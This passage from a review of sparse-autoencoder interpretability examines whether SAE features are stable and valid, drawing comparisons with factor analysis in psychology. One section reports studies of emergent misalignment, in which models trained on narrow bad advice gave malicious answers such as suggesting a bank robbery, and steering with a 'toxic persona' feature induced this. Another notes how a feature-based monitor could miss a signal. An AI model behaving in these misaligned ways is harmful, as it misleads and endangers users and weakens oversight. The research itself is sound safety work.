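Some hopes for AI safety depend on the strong claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) quotes the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model will never lie. This would require a complete list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones).

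### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but from different random starting weights. The same feature might be number 12 in one dictionary and number 30,000 in another, so they first had to match the dictionaries:

1. Compute the cosine between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other.
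2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Do this once for the decoder's directions and once for the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature activates.
4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Two random directions are very unlikely to have a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. In Pythia-160M, one of the smaller models in the study, activations have 768 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in such a space is almost always between −0.15 and 0.15.

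Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features from Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs from Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to label, so a single run can miss features that make sense. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using that label, a language model correctly predicted 87 per cent of the time whether the feature was active on a piece of text. The feature's cosine similarity to its paired feature in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

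Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that allowed more active features per input, and it increased with longer training. In GPT-2, TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, overlapped less than older SAEs, which penalise the sum of activations. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared, but they used the older type and smaller dictionaries.

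Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also used the Hungarian algorithm, but reported the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. This average reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features, trained on activations from Pythia-160M.

This result conflicts with the 42 per cent less than it seems. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, compared only the decoders, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Even so, 83 per cent of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which shows that low overlap isn't inevitable. The two teams disagree about the type of SAE, since TopK was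 among the most consistent in Song's comparison, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

Common features are more stable than rare ones. In Song's data, the average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Pairs with closer directions also had more similar labels. When a language model rated label similarity from 1 to 10, the closest pairs averaged 8.3 and the most distant 1.7.

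Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect consistency. Suppose a dictionary never produces the same activations from two different codes with at most k active features. Then, given enough suitable data, any two such dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with k active features must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. Sparsity can therefore remove rotation indeterminacy completely, even with more features than dimensions. But SAEs trained on language models never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and nobody knows whether the network's own variables are sparse enough.

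Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic with remainders. By the 20th pass through the data, reconstruction had stopped improving, but features from different runs were no more alike than random directions. Their average cosine similarity kept rising for over 1,000 passes, reaching 0.73, or 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore label features that more training would change.

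### Subspaces and features with several dimensions

Two runs can also find the same part of the space of activations and divide it differently. Suppose one run has three perpendicular features. Relative to these, a second run has features in the directions

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

These features are also perpendicular to each other, and each set can be written exactly in terms of the other. But the highest cosine between features from different sets is ⅔, so the two runs share no features under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

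In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The unstable features lay within subspaces that did reappear, each with fewer dimensions than the full space of activations. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Unstable features mattered little individually, and most of them responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

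This supports the weak claim, because a description can be useful if its most important parts are reliable. It also leaves open a narrower version of the strong claim, in which only the stable features are candidates for the network's variables. But features can be stable without being the right ones, just as repeated runs of LDA can produce the same wrong topics.

In some of these subspaces, there may be no correct set of single directions to find. Leask and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues finding that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle, on which a position takes two coordinates. An SAE could cover the circle with seven features, one for each day, or with some other number placed differently, but the network may be using the circle as a whole. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds could divide such a shape differently.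 Lamsiyah and colleagues report in their survey that some researchers now look for subspaces and curved surfaces instead of single directions.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, including one that responded to letters and one that responded to digits.

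In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" feature and leaving the general one off. The general feature is then active on most words that start with L but not on "lion". Its inactivity there doesn't mean that the network has no information about the first letter.

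An SAE can also merge features that the network keeps separate. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features might describe a blue square with "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine might have one feature for every combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, their activations sum to 2. A single "blue square" feature reconstructs the same point with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature, even if colour and shape are independent in both the data and the network.

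Leask and colleagues compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, they classed 657 features in the larger one as new, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 features, the largest size they tried.

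But larger dictionaries contain different kinds of features, not just more of them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. It described each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given the labels of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

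This is convincing evidence that the larger dictionary isn't geometrically atomic, but weaker evidence that the network has no variable for Einstein. The direction for a person may be close to the direction for science because the network uses both in similar contexts, and the network could still treat the person as a unit. The meta-SAE also left 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained, so "Einstein" may include something those parts don't capture.

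Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Grimmer and Stewart gave the same advice about the number of topics in a topic model, and it supports only the weak claim.

### Controls with random networks

Researchers usually judge a feature by whether a label can predict its activations. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on new passages. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what score this procedure gives when a model has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies of those models with random weights.

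In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a further control, the trained network received a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated. Those scores were close to chance, so the procedure can fail when the activations have no consistent relation to the text.

The random networks probably did well because they preserve some of the structure of their input. A word enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers still give different words different activations. An SAE can then find a feature for a single word, and a label such as "the word 'of'" will accurately predict when that feature activates. The label is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. A high score is therefore evidence for the weak claim, but it doesn't show that the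 network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one word or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models. Another team found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. SAE features can therefore reflect learning, although the average score often doesn't show it.

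Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the network. They used trained language models, including Gemma 2 2B, but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder's directions, so the SAE could learn only when to use each one. Another froze the encoder's weights. A third let the decoder's directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more.

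These handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent. They did nearly as well at detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 compared with 0.72), and just as well on a test that involved editing the network's activations.

A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. If an SAE can score well while its features stay within that angle of their random starting directions, it isn't surprising that different seeds lead to different dictionaries. The result shows that we can't tell from the usual scores whether the directions are the right ones. It doesn't follow that a fully trained SAE's features are arbitrary, because the constrained SAEs still learned a great deal from the network.

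*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Standard statistics showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each explanation of a network against explicit alternatives, as Dinga and colleagues did with the biotypes of depression.

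### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other modern types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and most of the features they found were the common ones.

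This was a hard test because twenty active features shared only 100 dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma had between 80 and 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions. Features interfere less when they have more dimensions to share, so an SAE could recover a real network's features better. But the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance even when nearly all its features are wrong, as Tom Swift's factors did for the metal blocks.

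Choosing the size of the dictionary is also difficult, because nobody knows how many true features a real network has. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 80 true features, a dictionary of 160 contained a close match for nearly all of them, with an average cosine of 0.95. But two such dictionaries matched each other less well, at 0.77. Each had 80 spare features, which the SAE used differently in each run. This may partly explain why larger dictionaries overlap less in language models. With only 80 features for 800 true ones, the average match to the true features fell to 0.75, and the match between dictionaries fell to 0.60.

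Another approach is to look for known concepts in a real network. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. They checked how SAE features from two language models related to these concepts.

Most features responded to only one concept, which is good discriminant evidence. But every concept was spread across several features, and a classifier generally stopped improving after about ten. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations with labeled examples tracked the concepts much better than the best single features did, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. A simple classifier is therefore usually a better choice than an SAE for a researcher who already knows what to look for.

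These results support the weak claim for exploring a network, where nobody starts with a list of concepts. They can't confirm the strong claim, even where the match is good, because a network could contain information about tense without using that feature to compute anything.

### Labels

A label can be wrong even when the feature is stable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 to repeat well-known experiments from the AI company Anthropic. They could extract and label features, but had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes, and some features activated in unexpected ways, as their title illustrates: *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so the feature might respond partly to spelling. Someone who labeled the feature after reading only passages about coffee would have no reason to suspect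 this.

Testing the label on new passages may not reveal the mistake either. If half the passages activate the feature and the rest are random text, few of the random ones will mention coffins. The label "coffee" will get a high score, and so might "hot drinks" or "breakfast". A better test would include passages about tea, cafés and funerals.

Testing a label only on random text creates the opposite problem. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that activates on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only 0.01 per cent of words. A random sample of 1,000 words has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no word that activates the feature, so the test would not show whether the label is right.

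One label can also fit several unrelated features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a check for this "descriptive collision", which is a form of the jingle fallacy. Two features might both have the label "legal language" when one responds to contracts and the other to court judgments. Anyone who searched the dictionary for legal features would then treat them as interchangeable.

Average scores can also be misleading because a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were harder to interpret than average and more likely to duplicate one another. An SAE can therefore have good labels for most of its features but poor labels for those that appear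 most often in explanations of what the network does.

### Neurons as an alternative

These problems have revived interest in neurons, partly because a network's neurons don't depend on an SAE's random seed. Another advantage is that the network applies a function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes mathematically different from all others. In factor analysis, by contrast, the data give no reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

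If two neurons replace negative numbers with zero, inputs of (1, −1) produce outputs of (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first turns them into (√2, 0). The neurons leave these unchanged because neither is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A network with rotated axes would therefore compute something different, so researchers call its axes privileged. In the factor model, the same two rotations would cancel out. Almost the only changes that preserve this network's results are renumbering the neurons, or scaling one up and compensating for it later.

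When a network has privileged axes, analysts don't have to use simple structure or a sparsity penalty to choose a rotation. But this doesn't guarantee that each axis means anything. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to have no single meaning.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly mistaken. He had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret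 only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by their most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

According to Cammarata, many apparently polysemantic neurons develop by extending an earlier role. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its responses had nothing in common.

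The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because the second developed from the first, a persistent researcher could find a history connecting almost any pair. Psychologists had the same difficulty with depression questionnaires, because the overlap they measured between them depended on how broadly they grouped the symptoms.

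Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more exact tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. When they switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the main part of the network, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. A language model given a neuron's label could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, so this test has the same weakness as the test of SAE labels. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons really are polysemantic.

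*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the network's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in two largely unrelated contexts: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This leaves open how often a neuron contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

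Even if most neurons are easy to label, an explanation may involve too many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

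Neurons still score poorly in other tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model wrote labels for 100 neurons from each of several networks and used them to sort 20 new passages per neuron, half of which activated it. The labels were right 57 to 67 per cent of the time for ordinary networks, against 50 per cent for guessing, and 87 per cent of the time for a network designed to have only a few neurons active at once. The networks and labelling methods both differ from those in the Goodfire work, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the neurons. A direct comparison would apply the same labelling method to neurons, SAE features and random directions in one network, with passages chosen to expose labels that are too broad.

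## What direct intervention on a network adds

The comparison between people and networks is imperfect because a researcher can set any activation in a network to any number, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test on as many identical copies as needed. Nobody can set a person's general intelligence or extraversion to a chosen value and see what changes. Psychologists have argued for a century about what their factors are, mostly using only correlations. Many of those arguments may not apply to interpretability researchers if they can test their factors by direct intervention.

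### Fat-handed interventions

In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) define X as a cause of Y if intervening to change X, while holding other variables fixed, changes Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. A drug trial can come close to meeting these conditions, because randomization balances the other variables on average and the pill can be made without any other ingredient that affects recovery.

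To learn how one mental state affects another, a psychologist has to change the first, and can do so only indirectly, through instructions, tasks or other stimuli. Such interventions are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. For example, nobody knows how to make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their anxiety, attention or motivation.

Eronen and Bringmann's main example is the theory that self-control is a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people resist a temptation, such as a plate of cookies, and then try another task that needs self-control. If they do badly, the resource may have run low, but resisting the cookies may also have left them annoyed or less motivated. Psychologists can't easily tell which, because they can measure these states only indirectly, for example through self-reports. The effect itself is also in doubt,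 since it was close to zero when many laboratories tried to replicate it in 2016.

In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) adds that these interventions are probably "soft", meaning they influence a variable without fixing its value. Realistically, psychologists can hold other causes fixed only across a group, and a result for a group may not be true of any one person in it. A stroke comes closest to an experiment on g, but it damages whatever happens to be nearby.

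### Ablation, steering and patching

A researcher can fix a value in a network exactly, check it afterwards, and test the same individual every time. Researchers commonly do this with an SAE in one of three ways. As before, h stands for the network's activations. Feature j has activation z<sub>j</sub> and direction d<sub>j</sub>.

- Ablation removes the feature. The researcher runs the network on a text, stops at the chosen layer, subtracts the feature's contribution, and lets the network finish: h′ = h − z<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>. Some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero.
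- Steering adds a chosen amount α of the feature, often at every word: h′ = h + αd<sub>j</sub>.
- Patching copies the feature's value from another text. The researcher records z<sub>j</sub> while the network reads "The capital of Italy is", then inserts that value while it reads "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patch has carried over something that affects the answer.

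If a feature has an activation of 4, ablation subtracts 4 units of its direction. Patching in a value of 6 adds 2 units.

All three are cases of a general formula that Lamsiyah and colleagues give in their survey:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited version of z. The simpler method is to replace h with the SAE's reconstruction, b + Dz′. But the reconstruction is never exact, so this also deletes the error e = h − (b + Dz), which may contain information the network needs.

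Suppose the network gives the correct answer a score of 10. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowers the score to 7, and also switching off one feature lowers it to 6. A researcher who compares 6 with 10 will think the feature is worth 4 points, although 3 of them come from leaving out the reconstruction error. An edit that changes nothing (z′ = z) reveals the problem, because the score should stay at 10 but falls to 7. The formula above keeps the error, so the score stays at 10. However, if the SAE has missed part of a concept, that part is in the error and remains after the feature is switched off.

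### Features for a misaligned persona

Steering became famous in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified a feature for it. The demonstration didn't compare steering with simpler methods, such as telling the model to talk about the bridge.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used steering to investigate why language models trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure computer code, often start to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. For example, after GPT-4o had learned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

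Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered the original model with each, and picked the ten that produced the most misaligned answers. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

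The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the retrained models less misaligned. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Its activation had already risen when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the usual tests detected no misalignment at that level.

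This is much better evidence than a good label, because what activates the feature, what it does and what it predicts are all consistent. There is also some discriminant evidence. On a broader set of prompts, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

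*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17 and 35 per cent of answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature for "harmful jailbreak persona" raised the rate from almost zero to 62 per cent. In Qwen, steering with the most effective feature produced a rate of only 16 per cent.

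They also ran a control that many demonstrations lack, steering the three smaller models with 50 features picked at random from the same list of those that had changed most. At the best strength for each feature, the random ones produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the features chosen by their labels. So the labels carry information about what a feature does, although only 25 of the 126 chosen features caused misalignment.

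Attempts to reduce misalignment gave less consistent results. If a feature made a retrained model misaligned, subtracting it should help. But the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently cure it, while another Gemma 2 feature reduced it to about 1 per cent. In Llama, adding a feature connected with the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical training from 23 to 2 per cent. A feature can therefore produce a behaviour without being the reason a particular model has it. Steering also probably doesn't reproduce what training did, because the 62 per cent is far more than training produced in that model.

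### A patch through a dormant route

An edit can even give exactly the predicted answer by a route that the network never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2024. The problem is easiest to see in a tiny invented network with three activations:

- c records whether the text is about Italy (1) or France (−1), but nothing later in the network reads it.
- d is 0 on every ordinary text, but the output would respond strongly to it.
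- r also records the country, and the output does depend on it.

The output is 0 × c + 2 × d + 1 × r. A positive output means "Rome" and a negative one "Paris".

Now suppose we patch only the part of the activations that lies along the direction in which c and d increase equally. Going from France to Italy changes c by 2 and leaves d unchanged. The part of this change along that direction is 1 for c and 1 for d.

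| | c | d | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about Italy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text about France | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Text about France, patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The patch changes "Paris" to "Rome" and matches the Italian output exactly. The direction also correlates perfectly with the country on ordinary texts, because c does. But in normal use the output depends only on r, which the patch did not change. The patch instead moved a signal from c, which has no effect on the output, into d, which has an effect but is normally inactive.

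Patching the two parts separately exposes the mistake. Copying c has no effect because nothing else in the network uses it, and copying d has no effect because it is 0 in both texts. Defenders of this kind of patching are right that the route through d is real, since it is in the weights, but that route can't explain why the network answers "Rome" when given a text about Italy.

SAEs should be less prone to this error than methods that search for the direction that changes the answer most. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and including something that is always 0 would do little to improve the reconstruction. But someone who steers with thousands of features and keeps the most effective ones is also selecting by effect, and could favour features that reach sensitive, rarely used parts of the network.

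### Edits outside the normal range

The same example shows why observation alone can't predict what an edit will do. If the output depended on −2 × d instead of 2 × d, the network would behave identically on every ordinary text, but the patched output would be −3 instead of 1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that when an edit moves activations in a direction in which they don't ordinarily vary, no statistic based on ordinary activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect.

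They tested whether this matters in practice on four pairs of models and SAEs. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter as large.

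Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results agree with it. They compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's score. Predictions from the feature's correlation with the output were right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes in response to a very small edit, were right in 91 to 97 per cent. The correlation method did worse than a coin toss, probably partly because it uses only the last word of the prompt and so predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there.

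This is a strong argument for intervening, but it also makes large edits harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues found that steering edits lay almost entirely outside the range of variation they observed among comparable prompts. Each group had at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten dimensions, so the network's full normal range is certainly wider. Still, adding a large multiple of a feature may produce activations that no real text would. Limiting incoherent answers rules out the worst cases, but a network can produce fluent sentences even when its activations are abnormal. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size, and using values that the feature takes on real texts.

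### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between words, later parts of the network partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the amount of repair varies between inputs.

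Suppose component A adds 3 points to the correct answer's score. Component B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 points if A is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 1 point and ablating B alone doesn't change it, so both look unimportant. Ablating them together lowers the score by 3 points.

Neuroscientists have also met the opposite error, in which an intervention makes a brain region's contribution look larger than it is. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the bird recovers its song if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other regions that depend on this one.

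Intervening on several components at once can reveal what testing them one at a time would miss. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could restore the other, so neither was necessary by itself. But testing every pair of features in a dictionary of 100,000 would take about five billion experiments.

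### Audits of individual features

Researchers often decide that an SAE has found a known concept because one of its features points in nearly the same direction as the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether such features also behave correctly. Most of the audit uses a toy network that squeezes 32 known variables into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on this network, then matched each variable to the feature with the closest direction.

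In the poor SAE, the matching feature never became active for 17 of the 22 variables (77 per cent), even when the variable was present by itself. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect. The paper's abstract gives the figure as up to 77 per cent of the features that pass a standard test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one of the 17 had passed it. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor SAE were inactive, as were 2 of the 22 that passed in the good one.

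The two failures in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored certain pairs of variables as opposite directions, each pair on a single line. The SAE learned one feature for each line, and because a feature's activation can't be negative, it responded to only one variable of the pair. Yet steering the feature backwards affected the other variable very precisely. In one case, that variable's output changed 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average.

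The network uses the direction, but the SAE fails to detect it, so it would be wrong to conclude that there is no causal effect. The feature would work for steering, but a monitor that relied on it would never raise an alarm.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never became active when its concept was present. Seven features are too few to estimate how often this happens. More worryingly, one feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

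### Steering without an SAE

If features are variables the network itself uses, we might expect them to be especially good for controlling it. The usual alternative is a simple difference of averages. To make a model answer in French, for example, a researcher averages its activations on French texts, subtracts the average on other texts, and steers the model with the difference.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report such a comparison on CLaS-Bench, which tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language and still answer the question. The simple direction scored 84.5, and a version that took the difference between SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple methods also steered better than SAEs, and none of the methods that edited activations beat a plain instruction in the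 prompt. A later paper replied that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

A feature that does worse in such a comparison may still be real. The difference between two averages may combine several of the network's variables that all make French output more likely, and so work better than any one of them. But the result does show that a direction can steer well without being a single natural variable, so successful steering with a feature is only weak evidence that the feature is such a variable.

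### The doubts that remain

Intervention removes the oldest doubt about latent factors, that a factor may accompany an outcome without affecting it. Adding the toxic persona feature produced malicious answers, which would not have happened if the feature had merely accompanied them. Psychologists cannot intervene this directly on g or extraversion. If they could raise one ability by a fixed amount and see whether the others changed, they could probably settle much of the dispute between g and mutualism.

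But intervention supports only a narrow claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, gives the example of an edit to a model's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests. The edit shows that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they are the model's only mechanism for refusing or that the edit will work against a new kind of attack.

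Rotation indeterminacy also remains under intervention, though in a weaker form. Suppose a network has two perpendicular variables, and only the first affects rudeness, by one point per unit. An SAE finds the same plane but turns the axes by about 37 degrees, so its features are 0.8 of the first variable plus 0.6 of the second, and 0.8 of the second minus 0.6 of the first. Steering by 10 units raises rudeness by 8 points with one feature and lowers it by 6 with the other. A researcher could report a feature for rudeness and a feature for politeness, both confirmed by experiment, although neither matches a variable in the network. Two SAEs trained from different seeds could share few features and both pass such a test.

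A feature's label can remain uncertain even when a researcher intervenes on the feature directly. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, points out that patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their minds go blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off the subject. These probably have different causes and effects, so it isn't clear what an intervention on impaired concentration would change. Similarly, a researcher who adds 10 units of a "coffee" feature knows exactly which numbers changed. But if the feature also responds to coffins, the researcher doesn't know which concept changed, and the intervention is fat-handed after all.

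## Which validation standards carry over to neural networks

Interpretability researchers can intervene directly on a network, but they still need other kinds of evidence, and researchers in psychology, medicine and genetics have tried most of them. The table compares the main cases. It leaves out how well each solution fitted its data, because nearly all fitted well.

| Extracted | Claimed | Passed | Failed | What survives |
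|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence (g), from ability tests | One cause raises every score | Separate test batteries give the same g | Rival theories predict the same correlations | A good predictor with an uncertain cause |
| Big Five, from questionnaires | Universal dimensions of personality | The factors reappear among online volunteers in many countries | Poor match among the Tsimane and in interview surveys | A good description of people for whom the items work |
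| Topics, from word counts | Themes of the documents | People recognize many of them | Repeated runs can agree on the wrong topics | A way to find and sort texts |
| Schizotypy, from symptom scores | A category with members and non-members | Early taxometric plots | Comparison with simulated continua | Probably a continuum |
| Diabetes subtypes, from clinical measurements | Groups that could guide treatment | Similar clusters in many countries | Simulated patients without groups give the same clusters, and simple measures usually predict better | Evidence that people develop diabetes in different ways |
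| Depression biotypes, from brain scans | Four kinds of depression | Improved brain scores predict symptoms in held-out patients | A single cloud of simulated patients gives equally good clusters | A continuous link between scans and symptoms |
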